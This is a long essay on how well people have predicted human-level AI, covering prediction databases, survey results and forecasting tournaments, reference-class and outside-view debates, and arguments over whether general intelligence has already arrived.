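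Few experts in the 1980s promised human-level AI, so the decade should not be counted as another mass failure to deliver it. A search for published predictions of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated the growth in computing power to the point where computers would match the brain, and their reasoning had little to do with expert systems. Senior researchers also tried to lower expectations. At a 1984 panel discussion, near the height of the boom, Drew McDermott warned of an "AI winter" if the public expected too much. Exceptions included Lenat's hope that Cyc would begin to teach itself and a ten-year Japanese government plan to build intelligent computers.

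### Ninety-five predictions and a misread spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) is the best-known attempt to study the record as a whole. It uses a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI.

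The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint if the author gave a range, and the stated year if the author gave it a 50% probability. If the author dated only something slightly below or above human level, he used that date unadjusted. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "during this century".

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between two predictions were common. But there was a modest cluster between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. This fits an old joke that AI is always about twenty years away, because that is soon enough to be interesting and late enough that the forecaster will have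 moved on. Armstrong and Sotala rejected a rival explanation, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They concluded that experts showed no sign of predicting better than anyone else. This seemed reasonable, since experts do best when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody has had such feedback on a prediction of human-level AI.

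In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, showed that this conclusion rested on a mistake. The public version of the database has no column that separates experts from non-experts. Another column records how each forecaster arrived at the prediction, and "expert authority" is one possible entry. This label appears to cover experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts told them. Experts who gave a model or an argument fell into the other group. Exactly 62 predictions carry the label, and Sotala agreed that it had probably been used to identify the experts. Good, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appear in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counts as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematics of general intelligence, does not.

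Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters in an edited version of the data. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
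| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

So the groups do differ, and the people working on general intelligence were the most optimistic. The percentages come from small samples, and they don't show which group was most accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived. The correction removes the evidence that experts know no more than the public, without showing that they know more. The forecasts still disagree widely after the correction, and since at most one date can be right, most of these forecasters must be wrong by decades.

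### Which predictions end up in the record

AGI researchers may be optimistic because someone who thinks a problem will take two centuries is less likely to spend a career on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this selection makes the median expert prediction about two decades too early. It also estimates that public statements are earlier than survey responses by less than a decade, because people are more likely to publish exciting dates. Both estimates are too rough to use as a standard correction to every forecast. Commercial interest may also make predictions more optimistic. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a remark in *The Economist* that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing".

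Collections of predictions are also biased by where the collectors looked. Muehlhauser sorted the individual forecasts in the Singularity Institute's collection into 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These add up to 75, but he gives the total as 65 and says the first three categories make up about 70% of it, so 29 is probably a slip for 19. With either total, most of the forecasts come from three narrow sources, one of which overlaps with the circle that collected them. Muehlhauser therefore warns against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

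Even a perfect collection of predictions would have another distortion. Until human-level AI arrives, a prediction that it will come by a given year can only fail or remain open, and a prediction that it will take more than a century cannot fail. So in 2012, every prediction that had come due had been too early, and this would have been true whether human-level AI was ten years away or a thousand. The 15 failed predictions therefore don't show that a typical prediction is too early.

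### The sceptics

In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published one of the first book-length attacks on AI. He argued that intelligent machines are incompatible with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Muehlhauser points out that Taube never answers the obvious reply that the brain is intelligent without violating the theorem, so a machine might be too. Armstrong and Sotala add, against the philosopher John Lucas's version of the argument, that nobody has written down the corresponding statement that a human could not prove, so nobody knows whether people would do any better than a machine.

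Taube also argued that translation needs intuition, because the words of two languages do not match one to one, and that computers cannot have intuition. He gave little reason for thinking computers cannot have it, and machine translation is now routine. Muehlhauser stopped reading Taube's book after the first four chapters because he found them so unpersuasive, so his verdict may be unfair to the rest.

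Hubert Dreyfus did much better. Historians disagree about his 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and some describe him as badly misinformed. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them, but after reading the report he thought Dreyfus had criticized the methods of the 1960s for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he read it knowing how the next fifty years went, and cannot be sure it would have convinced him in 1965. AI researchers rarely answered Dreyfus at the time, and often misrepresented him when they did. Dreyfus's broader statements about digital computers have held up less well, because today's neural networks run on them.

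Claude Shannon and John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, doubted that progress would be fast, not that it was possible. In a 1961 discussion, McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually read, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Two years later, Shannon wrote that simulated networks of nerve cells were an important line of research with a long future, but that he expected nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in knowledge of the brain. He put the number of nerve cells in the brain at some ten billion (the actual figure is about 86 billion) and the number in the best simulations at only a few thousand. His forecast was good, since networks of this general kind did not widely beat other methods until 2012.

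Muehlhauser guesses that if he had spent less than 15 hours studying AI in those years, mostly talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. If he is right, people could already justify doubts about the predicted pace by studying the technology, and they had few earlier failures to go on.

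Some later sceptics have changed their minds. After attending an effective altruism conference in 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote an article worrying that the movement was neglecting the world's poor to speculate about a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he called this a mistake. He had assumed that if AI were about to become so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He had also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He now thinks these groups were worse at prediction than he had supposed, and he has much more trust in the people who took AI seriously in 2015.

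Matthews's change of mind supports a narrower conclusion than his title suggests. The "AI people" were right that AI would improve quickly and matter a great deal, but that doesn't show they were right about when machines would reach human level. Matthews also mentions the Extropians, a group of futurists whose forecasts went badly wrong. The 1990s futurists in Muehlhauser's count gathered partly on an Extropian mailing list, and at least one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, became a leading figure among those worried about AI. So how good the group's record looks depends on whom one includes and which predictions one counts.

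### Forecasts that progress overtook

Between 2022 and 2026, forecasters underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it. In 2016, Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and she repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording. The writer Scott Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), but warned that deciding when AI first achieved something is subjective.

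The 2016 group did well. By his count, they were too early on six milestones and too late on six. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year. The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones came sooner than they expected, eight of them outside their 90% confidence intervals, and none came later. They gave dates several years in the future for some tasks that AI had already mastered, such as playing poker at championship level. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, reached five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years.

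Alexander suggests that many respondents may have picked a length of time that sounded right for a moderately difficult task, such as six years, regardless of the date on which they were asked. If the task was then achieved in 2023, a guess of six years would look prescient if made in 2016 but would be five years too late if made in 2022. The surveys partly support him, because the median milestone date moved three years later over the six years between them. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to the same dates, and would have moved six years if they had kept to the same lengths of time. If he is right, the accuracy of the 2016 survey was partly luck.

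Professional forecasters had a similar experience. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions about world events. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared their answers with events on 38 of the 172 questions. These are the probabilities they had given to what AI systems then achieved:

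| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

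The same general improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are not four independent mistakes. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Those who did well on these questions held no particular view about the longer term, so their short-run success was no guide to whose long-term forecasts to trust.

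The institute's later panel of experts also underestimated progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the post that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

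In spring 2026 the panel predicted progress on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long a skilled person needs for software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The best system's length was then 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

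Not everyone underestimated AI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people around the start of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior and inclined to expect powerful AI fairly soon. As a group, they were about right on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, scored her own answers on her blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark results and greatly underestimated revenue. One year is a short test, but it suggests that people who expect fast progress do not always overshoot, and that forecasters can overestimate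 a system's scores while underestimating how much people will pay for it.

### The present disagreement over dates

These results don't settle when human-level AI will arrive, and current estimates vary widely. The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers for the year by which they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023. It was 2042 in the latest survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey.

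The same surveys also show that these dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace asked in 2016 about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2138, which was 77 years later, though she regarded the two questions as nearly the same. In the latest round the gap was still 56 years. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to that round replied, and its organisers think that people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less, are probably underrepresented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. These biases could push the median in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

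Survey dates have not always moved earlier. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that the experts they polled gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents to the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys gave later dates, and the median returned to the 2040 to 2050 range only in the 2023 survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered in April and May 2026, seems to expect AGI later still. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Because the 2050 date is conditional, quoting it alone overstates the panel's confidence. If one treats the median answers as a single person's beliefs, the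 chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The definition is also strict, requiring an AI system to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

A looser definition gives very different answers. In early October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said such a system already exists, 24.3% expected one within two years, and 3.9% said it would never exist. This was a small poll by a trade publication, but it shows that researchers can now disagree about whether human-level AI already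 exists, partly because they mean different things by it.

People inside the leading AI companies expect faster progress than people outside them. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff at Anthropic, where the study originated, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff see the newest systems first, but many probably joined because they already expected fast progress. The gap could therefore reflect better information, a more optimistic temperament, or both.

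### What a missed date implies about a theory

Predictions about human-level AI have erred in both directions, so the record does not justify always moving forecasts later or always moving them earlier. The pioneers of AI expected human-level machines much too soon, and Shannon and Pierce were right to doubt them. But those who argued that machines could never do certain things have a poor record where their claims have been tested, and since 2022 many careful forecasters have underestimated progress, at least on benchmarks. Alexander observes that optimists and sceptics each treat these errors as a reason to shift the date in the direction they already favoured. Someone who remembers only one period will also skew forecasts, later if it is the 1960s and earlier if it is the past few years.

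A missed deadline can be weak evidence against a new theory of intelligence. Suppose someone gives a theory a 20% chance of being right, its author promises a human-level machine within fifteen years, and a wrong theory could not produce one. If researchers with correct theories met such deadlines nine times in ten, a missed deadline would lower the estimate from 20% to about 2%. If they met them only one time in ten, the estimate would fall only to about 18%. The history of AI forecasts strongly suggests that the lower success rate is closer to the truth. The worse AI researchers are at predicting dates, the less their missed dates count against their theories. If a sceptic cites a long list of missed dates as evidence that the field cannot forecast, the same list is evidence that those dates were a poor test of the theories.

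A sceptic can answer, with some justification, that a badly wrong date reveals a badly wrong understanding of the problem. When McCarthy said that AI was harder than he had thought, he was admitting that he had not seen what stood in the way. But the evidence is the obstacle he missed, and the wrong date only draws attention to it. The General Problem Solver did badly because someone had to formulate every problem for it. That would have counted just as heavily against it if Simon had never named a year, so counting the missed date as well would count the same weakness twice.

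Dates matter more when they follow from the theory. Moravec and Waltz reasoned that AI would match people roughly when computers matched the brain. Cotra elaborated this idea in 2020 by estimating how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the brain and when someone would be willing to pay for it. She arrived at 2052, and two years later moved her own estimate to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her and partly because she had revised some of her assumptions, including the cost of computing. If 2040 passes without such a system, the cause could be slower chips or less investment, neither of which would count against the central idea. Strong evidence against that idea would be systems that fall far short of human ability despite being trained with all the computing power the model requires, whatever the year.

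Researchers seem to separate the question of whether AGI will arrive soon from whether anyone has found the right theory of it. In the Cybernews poll, 66% thought that AGI already exists or will within five years, and 52.4% thought that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. If all 103 people answered both questions, at least 18% of them, or about 19 people, held both views.

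## What is the base rate of correct theories of general intelligence?

Since missed dates are a poor test of a theory, a sceptic who wants to use the history of AI has to ask how the theories themselves turned out. The base rate depends on which theories the sceptic lists and how they judge each one, even though many people who know the field would say that researchers have proposed a few dozen grand theories and that none worked.

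### An attempt at a count

A list of theories of general intelligence should include means-ends analysis, the symbol hypothesis, the single-layer perceptron, Cyc, Hawkins's theory of the neocortex, and Soar, Newell's last architecture. It should also include the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1980s idea that intelligence can arise from layers of simple behaviours, without a central model of the world. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that the brain works by minimising a measure of surprise belongs on the list, as does the 2021 proposal by David Silver and colleagues that maximising reward is enough for general intelligence. So does the scaling hypothesis, the claim that general intelligence results from training simple learning systems with enough computation and data. There is no agreed list, so suppose a careful historian ends up with 20.

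Some candidates are hard to judge. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI may be right if a theory only has to define general intelligence, but it fails if the theory also has to provide a way to build it, because no computer can run AIXI. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a mind made of many simple agents, but Minsky denied that any single principle explains intelligence, so it is unclear whether his theory belongs on the list.

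The historian also has to decide whether neural networks are one theory or many, how to count undecided theories, and how far to search for forgotten ones, since hundreds of obscure people may have published a theory of the mind. The table shows how much these choices change the base rate. Its last column gives the probability that a new theory is right, using the base rate as the prior and then updating on the theory's content. It assumes this content is ten times as probable if the theory is right as if it is wrong.

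| How the historian counts | Right | Total | Base rate | Credence after the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, none right so far | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| All 20, scaling hypothesis right | 1 | 20 | 5% | 34% |
| The same, without five undecided theories | 1 | 15 | 7% | 42% |
| All 20, but with neural networks as ten theories, one of them right | 1 | 29 | 3% | 26% |
| All 20 plus 80 obscure theories, scaling hypothesis right | 1 | 100 | 1% | 9% |

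Nobody should use the raw rate of zero in the top row as a prior, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever one multiplies them by. Nothing in a new theory could persuade someone who started there. Statisticians have formulas that turn 0 in 20 into a small positive probability.

Theories about how to build a mind were bound to go a long time without a confirmed success, because nobody can show that one is right until some machine is generally intelligent. A historian counting in 1990 would have found no successes even if one of the theories was correct but needed faster computers. Neuroscientists, by contrast, could confirm a theory of how the brain works without anyone building an intelligent machine.

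### Which class does a new theory belong to?

Even a perfect list would leave open whether it is the right list to use. Suppose someone publishes a mathematical theory of learning and claims that it is enough for general intelligence. It belongs to at least four reference classes:

- **Grand theories of intelligence.** The rate is somewhere between 0% and 7% on the counts above.
- **Claims of a breakthrough in AI.** These include Deep Blue's victory at chess and the image-recognition network of 2012, so the rate is well above zero. How far above depends on how many press releases one counts.
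- **Ambitious theories in young sciences.** Phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, did not exist. But the atomic theory, the germ theory of disease and natural selection were all right about something fundamental. A list taken from textbooks will look too favourable, because textbooks give more space to the winners.
- **Mathematical theories of learning.** Nearly all of their published theorems are true. Rosenblatt's perceptron shows why this is little comfort, since the theorem about its learning rule was correct and the hope that such a machine would resemble the brain was not.

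Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which class one chooses. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that is informative enough to guide reasoning and decisions, not only the view that probabilities are frequencies. He separates two versions of the problem. The metaphysical version asks what *the* probability of a case really is. Hájek thinks this question no longer arises once one accepts that every probability is conditional on something. For example, the probability that the new theory is right could be 3% given only that it is a grand theory of intelligence, and 20% given only that it comes from a young science. These figures do not conflict, because they are conditional on different facts.

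The epistemological version of the problem is which of these probabilities a person should act on, and Hájek concedes that it remains. Someone deciding whether to fund the theory knows that it belongs to all four classes and can't use four different priors. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works well for human lifespans, because insurers have data on millions of people and can narrow the class a long way while keeping the statistics reliable. For theories of intelligence, even the broad class has only about 20 members with disputed verdicts, and narrowing it to, say, mathematical theories based on learning leaves a handful.

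Success also means something different in each class. A new theory could have true theorems and lead to a useful product but still be wrong about general intelligence. These different standards explain much of the gap between the four rates, so a reader can close part of that gap by first deciding what the theory has to achieve. If the claim is that one principle is *sufficient* for general intelligence, the truth of its theorems isn't the relevant measure of success, so the high rate for mathematics doesn't apply.

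### The dispute over outside views

The same difficulty underlies a long argument about whether anyone can take an outside view of AI. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on a mailing list in 2005. Yudkowsky held that an outside view needs data close to independent and identically distributed, meaning that the cases come from the same source and don't influence one another. Past attempts to write a school curriculum roughly meet this condition, but he thought nothing did so for the arrival of AI. Hanson (2005) replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that the condition was unnecessary. He wrote that one can run a statistical analysis on any set of cases, and that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He pointed to simple linear models, which often predict better than experts even though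 the world is not linear.

Hanson also suggested a class that would cover AI, which was to collect predictions of events that the forecaster considered unlike anything before and see how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of what he would find when he chose this class, and asked why one should not use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson granted that leaving out cases because of how they would affect the result causes bias. But his suggestion is useful because the author of each failed theory would also have said "this time is different". According to the same discussion, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, such authors are easily carried away because the risk of overconfidence grows as people build up momentum for an unlikely outcome by imagining how it would happen.

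*Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a contributor who writes as taw, took the argument much further. It grouped the singularity, a transformation of the world by machines more intelligent than people, with all earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, and superhuman AI with beliefs in almost omnipotent beings. According to taw, both classes have a success rate of 0%, and readers could accept the conclusion, find a convincing class in which such things do come true, or explain why the outside view fails here. The strongest version of this argument is about bias. People have always been strongly drawn to such beliefs, and many believers were intelligent and had detailed reasons, so having detailed reasons now is not evidence that the current belief is an exception.

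The best reply came from a commenter called Roko, who asked why reference classes work. They work because cases that share visible features often share the hidden ones that determine what happens, and they fail when the visible feature has little to do with the cause. taw's post also dismissed cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, because it promises a very long life, as religions and alchemists do. Roko pointed out that cryonics looks more promising when grouped with medical treatments that have an accepted scientific theory behind them. Another commenter proposed the class of techniques that reverse what doctors once considered death, such as resuscitation and heart transplants, then criticised that class too, because the heart is a pump and the brain is not. The exchange was productive because both commenters were arguing about mechanisms.

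Yudkowsky replied to taw that such a rule predicts that nothing ever happens for the first time, so it would have ruled out the aeroplane. Another commenter answered that the Wright brothers are a selected example, since most people who promise something amazing fail to deliver it. Both points are fair. In 1900 nobody had built a flying machine or a perpetual motion machine, but a sensible person could still have judged the flying machine more plausible, because birds fly and physics gives independent reasons to think perpetual motion impossible.

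taw's class is also a poor fit for a theory of intelligence. Whether some principle explains how people learn has little to do with whether a godlike being will appear. The theory could be true and the machines built on it quite modest.

Yudkowsky's general objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* is that people use the phrase to end a discussion without settling it. He also describes experiments in which the outside view gives the better prediction. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they usually finished. Because the next essay will be much like the many before it, a forecaster who has asked when the students finished last time can reasonably ignore their plans.

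Hanson's best-known outside view of AI rests on much less data. He noted that growth had sped up abruptly only a few times. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, the number of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy eventually about every 15 years. From these he extrapolated that the next phase would double in one to two weeks. Yudkowsky found this interesting but thought the cases were too different from one another to justify ignoring other arguments, and he didn't see how evidence about students' essays could justify it either. He also noted that Hanson's outside view predicts an enormous change, while taw's predicts none. If he had to choose a reference class, he would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life. He calls trading reference classes in this way "reference class tennis".

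Hanson answered in the comments that he had spent more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments, so it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion. He saw inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. An outside view uses features close to the surface, whose value is widely known, while an inside view uses more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He proposed that each side look at how well its concepts had served others who relied on them. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson does not usually try to end discussions, but maintained that the growth post had done so. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* suggests that Hanson is open to evidence, since he asks for concrete outside-view models of why AI might come soon and for examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system, which could change his view of intelligence.

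A second pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, defended even superficial comparisons in *In Defense of the Outside View*, arguing that a surface similarity is harder to fake than a long chain of reasoning and that several similarities together can add up to stronger evidence. cousin_it conceded that some reference classes containing the singularity have success rates above 0%, and also answered the objection that new technologies keep arriving. One can be 90% sure that each speculative technology won't appear and still expect some of them to. With 20 independent technologies, the chance that none appears is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Similarly, someone can doubt every individual theory of intelligence and still be fairly confident that one of them, or a later one, will turn out right.

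This defence does not establish how much evidence a superficial similarity provides. The similarity may carry some information and still have a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. As one commenter observed, people sometimes predict better when they ignore relevant details, and only studies of human judgement can show when this happens.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed in *Taboo "Outside View"* that people stop using the term. He had noticed them using it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias, averaging several methods, and finding an idea too weird. His impression was that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, yet all of them benefited from the good reputation of reference classes in forecasting research. He didn't object to any of these methods, but wanted people to name the one they were using.

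A critical review under Kokotajlo's post argued that people also misuse the word "truth", and that the remedy is to ask what they mean. Another reader still found the two labels useful, because arguments from patterns differ from arguments about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his own. His list is helpful whichever side one takes. Someone who says "we have heard this before" may have counted earlier theories or may just find the new one strange, and only a count gives a base rate.

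### Is the number of successes still zero?

How one judges the scaling hypothesis changes the count more than any other judgement. Its defenders can point to systems that have learned to write, program and do mathematics from enormous amounts of data, without anyone writing down the rules. In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that general intelligence has arrived. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They think fairness requires judging machines the way people judge one another, by conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head.

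They sort the evidence into three levels, as Erika Johnson explains for the University of California. At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever do. They judge that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that nobody requires more of a person to consider them intelligent.

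Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour can't be the only criterion, because a big enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. People infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, and what they know about how a system came about is legitimate evidence. Daniel Story noticed a shift in the definition. If general intelligence means doing nearly everything human cognition does, it seems to include controlling a body, yet the four dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans.

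Maudlin's table shows that correct behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the claim that correct behaviour is sufficient in practice because, as Maudlin acknowledges, no such table could fit in the visible universe. A system of ordinary size that answers new questions well must therefore work some other way. Whether that counts as intelligence is still in dispute.

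Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a more empirical case in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in *Nature*. They accuse Chen and his colleagues of weakening the definition, and return to the one Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave in 2007, which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. By that definition, a system has to cope reliably with unfamiliar situations, and high scores on known tests do not prove that it can, particularly when companies train systems on similar questions. They cite medical models that became unstable after small changes to the questions and gave correct answers even when key information was missing, which suggests that the models had found a shortcut.

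In another comparison, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a firm answer. This is stronger evidence than a list of embarrassing mistakes because it shows a systematic difference that is not visible in the overall scores. However, it covers only one kind of task, and intelligent people can be overconfident too.

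Quattrociocchi and colleagues' economic evidence is weaker. They cite 2023 studies on how few workplace tasks AI could do reliably, but those studies concerned much older systems. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, and a small effect could equally result from firms being slow to reorganise. Their statement that models struggle with long tasks needs a date, because the best result on METR's measure of task length roughly doubled in the spring of 2026 alone.

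*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, rejects the scaling hypothesis on the grounds that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little data, which more computation does not provide. Its example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after imitating a large collection of human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The essay also relies on a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that repeating the scale-up companies have already made in one stage of language-model training would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

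The argument about learning speed is serious if quick learning is part of the definition. Chen and his colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years is as good as one who needed a single year. That reply works for a fixed skill, but less well for a job that keeps changing. The essay's other main argument is that no language model has ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. This is harder to defend now, since even Quattrociocchi and his co-authors accept that models have found correct proofs for some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's caveat that these proofs mostly come from quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and note that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

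Even if current systems are generally intelligent, scaling may not be the whole reason. Developers also train models on human feedback, reward them for correct solutions and connect them to search engines and other software. If all of this counts as simple learning with more computation, the scaling hypothesis is well supported but so broad that it rules out little. If each addition counts as a separate idea, scaling was necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

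It would be a mistake to count the scaling hypothesis as a failure, because systems built on it do a wider range of intellectual work than any built on a rival theory. But it is a full success only under a definition of general intelligence that many researchers reject. In the Cybernews poll, fewer than a quarter of the researchers said that a system with general intelligence already exists. The raw rate for the historian's 20 theories is therefore either 0 in 20 or 1 in 20, depending on how the scaling hypothesis is counted. Someone who thinks the two verdicts are equally likely can use the average, half a success in 20, or 2.5%.

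A higher base rate does not help every new theory, however. If scaling is sufficient for general intelligence, a theory that implies scaling will fail is wrong, even if the base rate is 1 in 20. A theory that explains why scaling works, or that offers a second route to general intelligence, could still be right.

### A limit that needs no history

One upper limit on credence does not depend on how earlier theories fared. Suppose there are *N* theories and at most one of them can be true. The probability that one of them is true is then the sum of their separate probabilities, and no probability can exceed 1:

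*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ≤ 1

Credences in *N* mutually exclusive theories sum to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/*N*. For 20 theories, that limit is 5%. If there is a 30% chance that all of them are wrong, the average is 0.7/20, or 3.5%.

A field can produce a long list of failed theories and still succeed completely. If 20 researchers propose 20 incompatible explanations and one of them is right, the field has solved its problem, even though 95% of its theories have failed. The failures show that the field produced many rival theories, but they are little evidence of whether it was good at finding the truth.

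The limit applies to the average, so a single theory can exceed it. One theory could deserve 90% while the other 19 share the remaining 10%. A person who knows nothing that distinguishes the theories should give each of them at most 1/*N*, and should move away from that figure based on a theory's content. Splitting one theory into ten versions also lowers the average, but it doesn't make it less likely that one of those versions is right.

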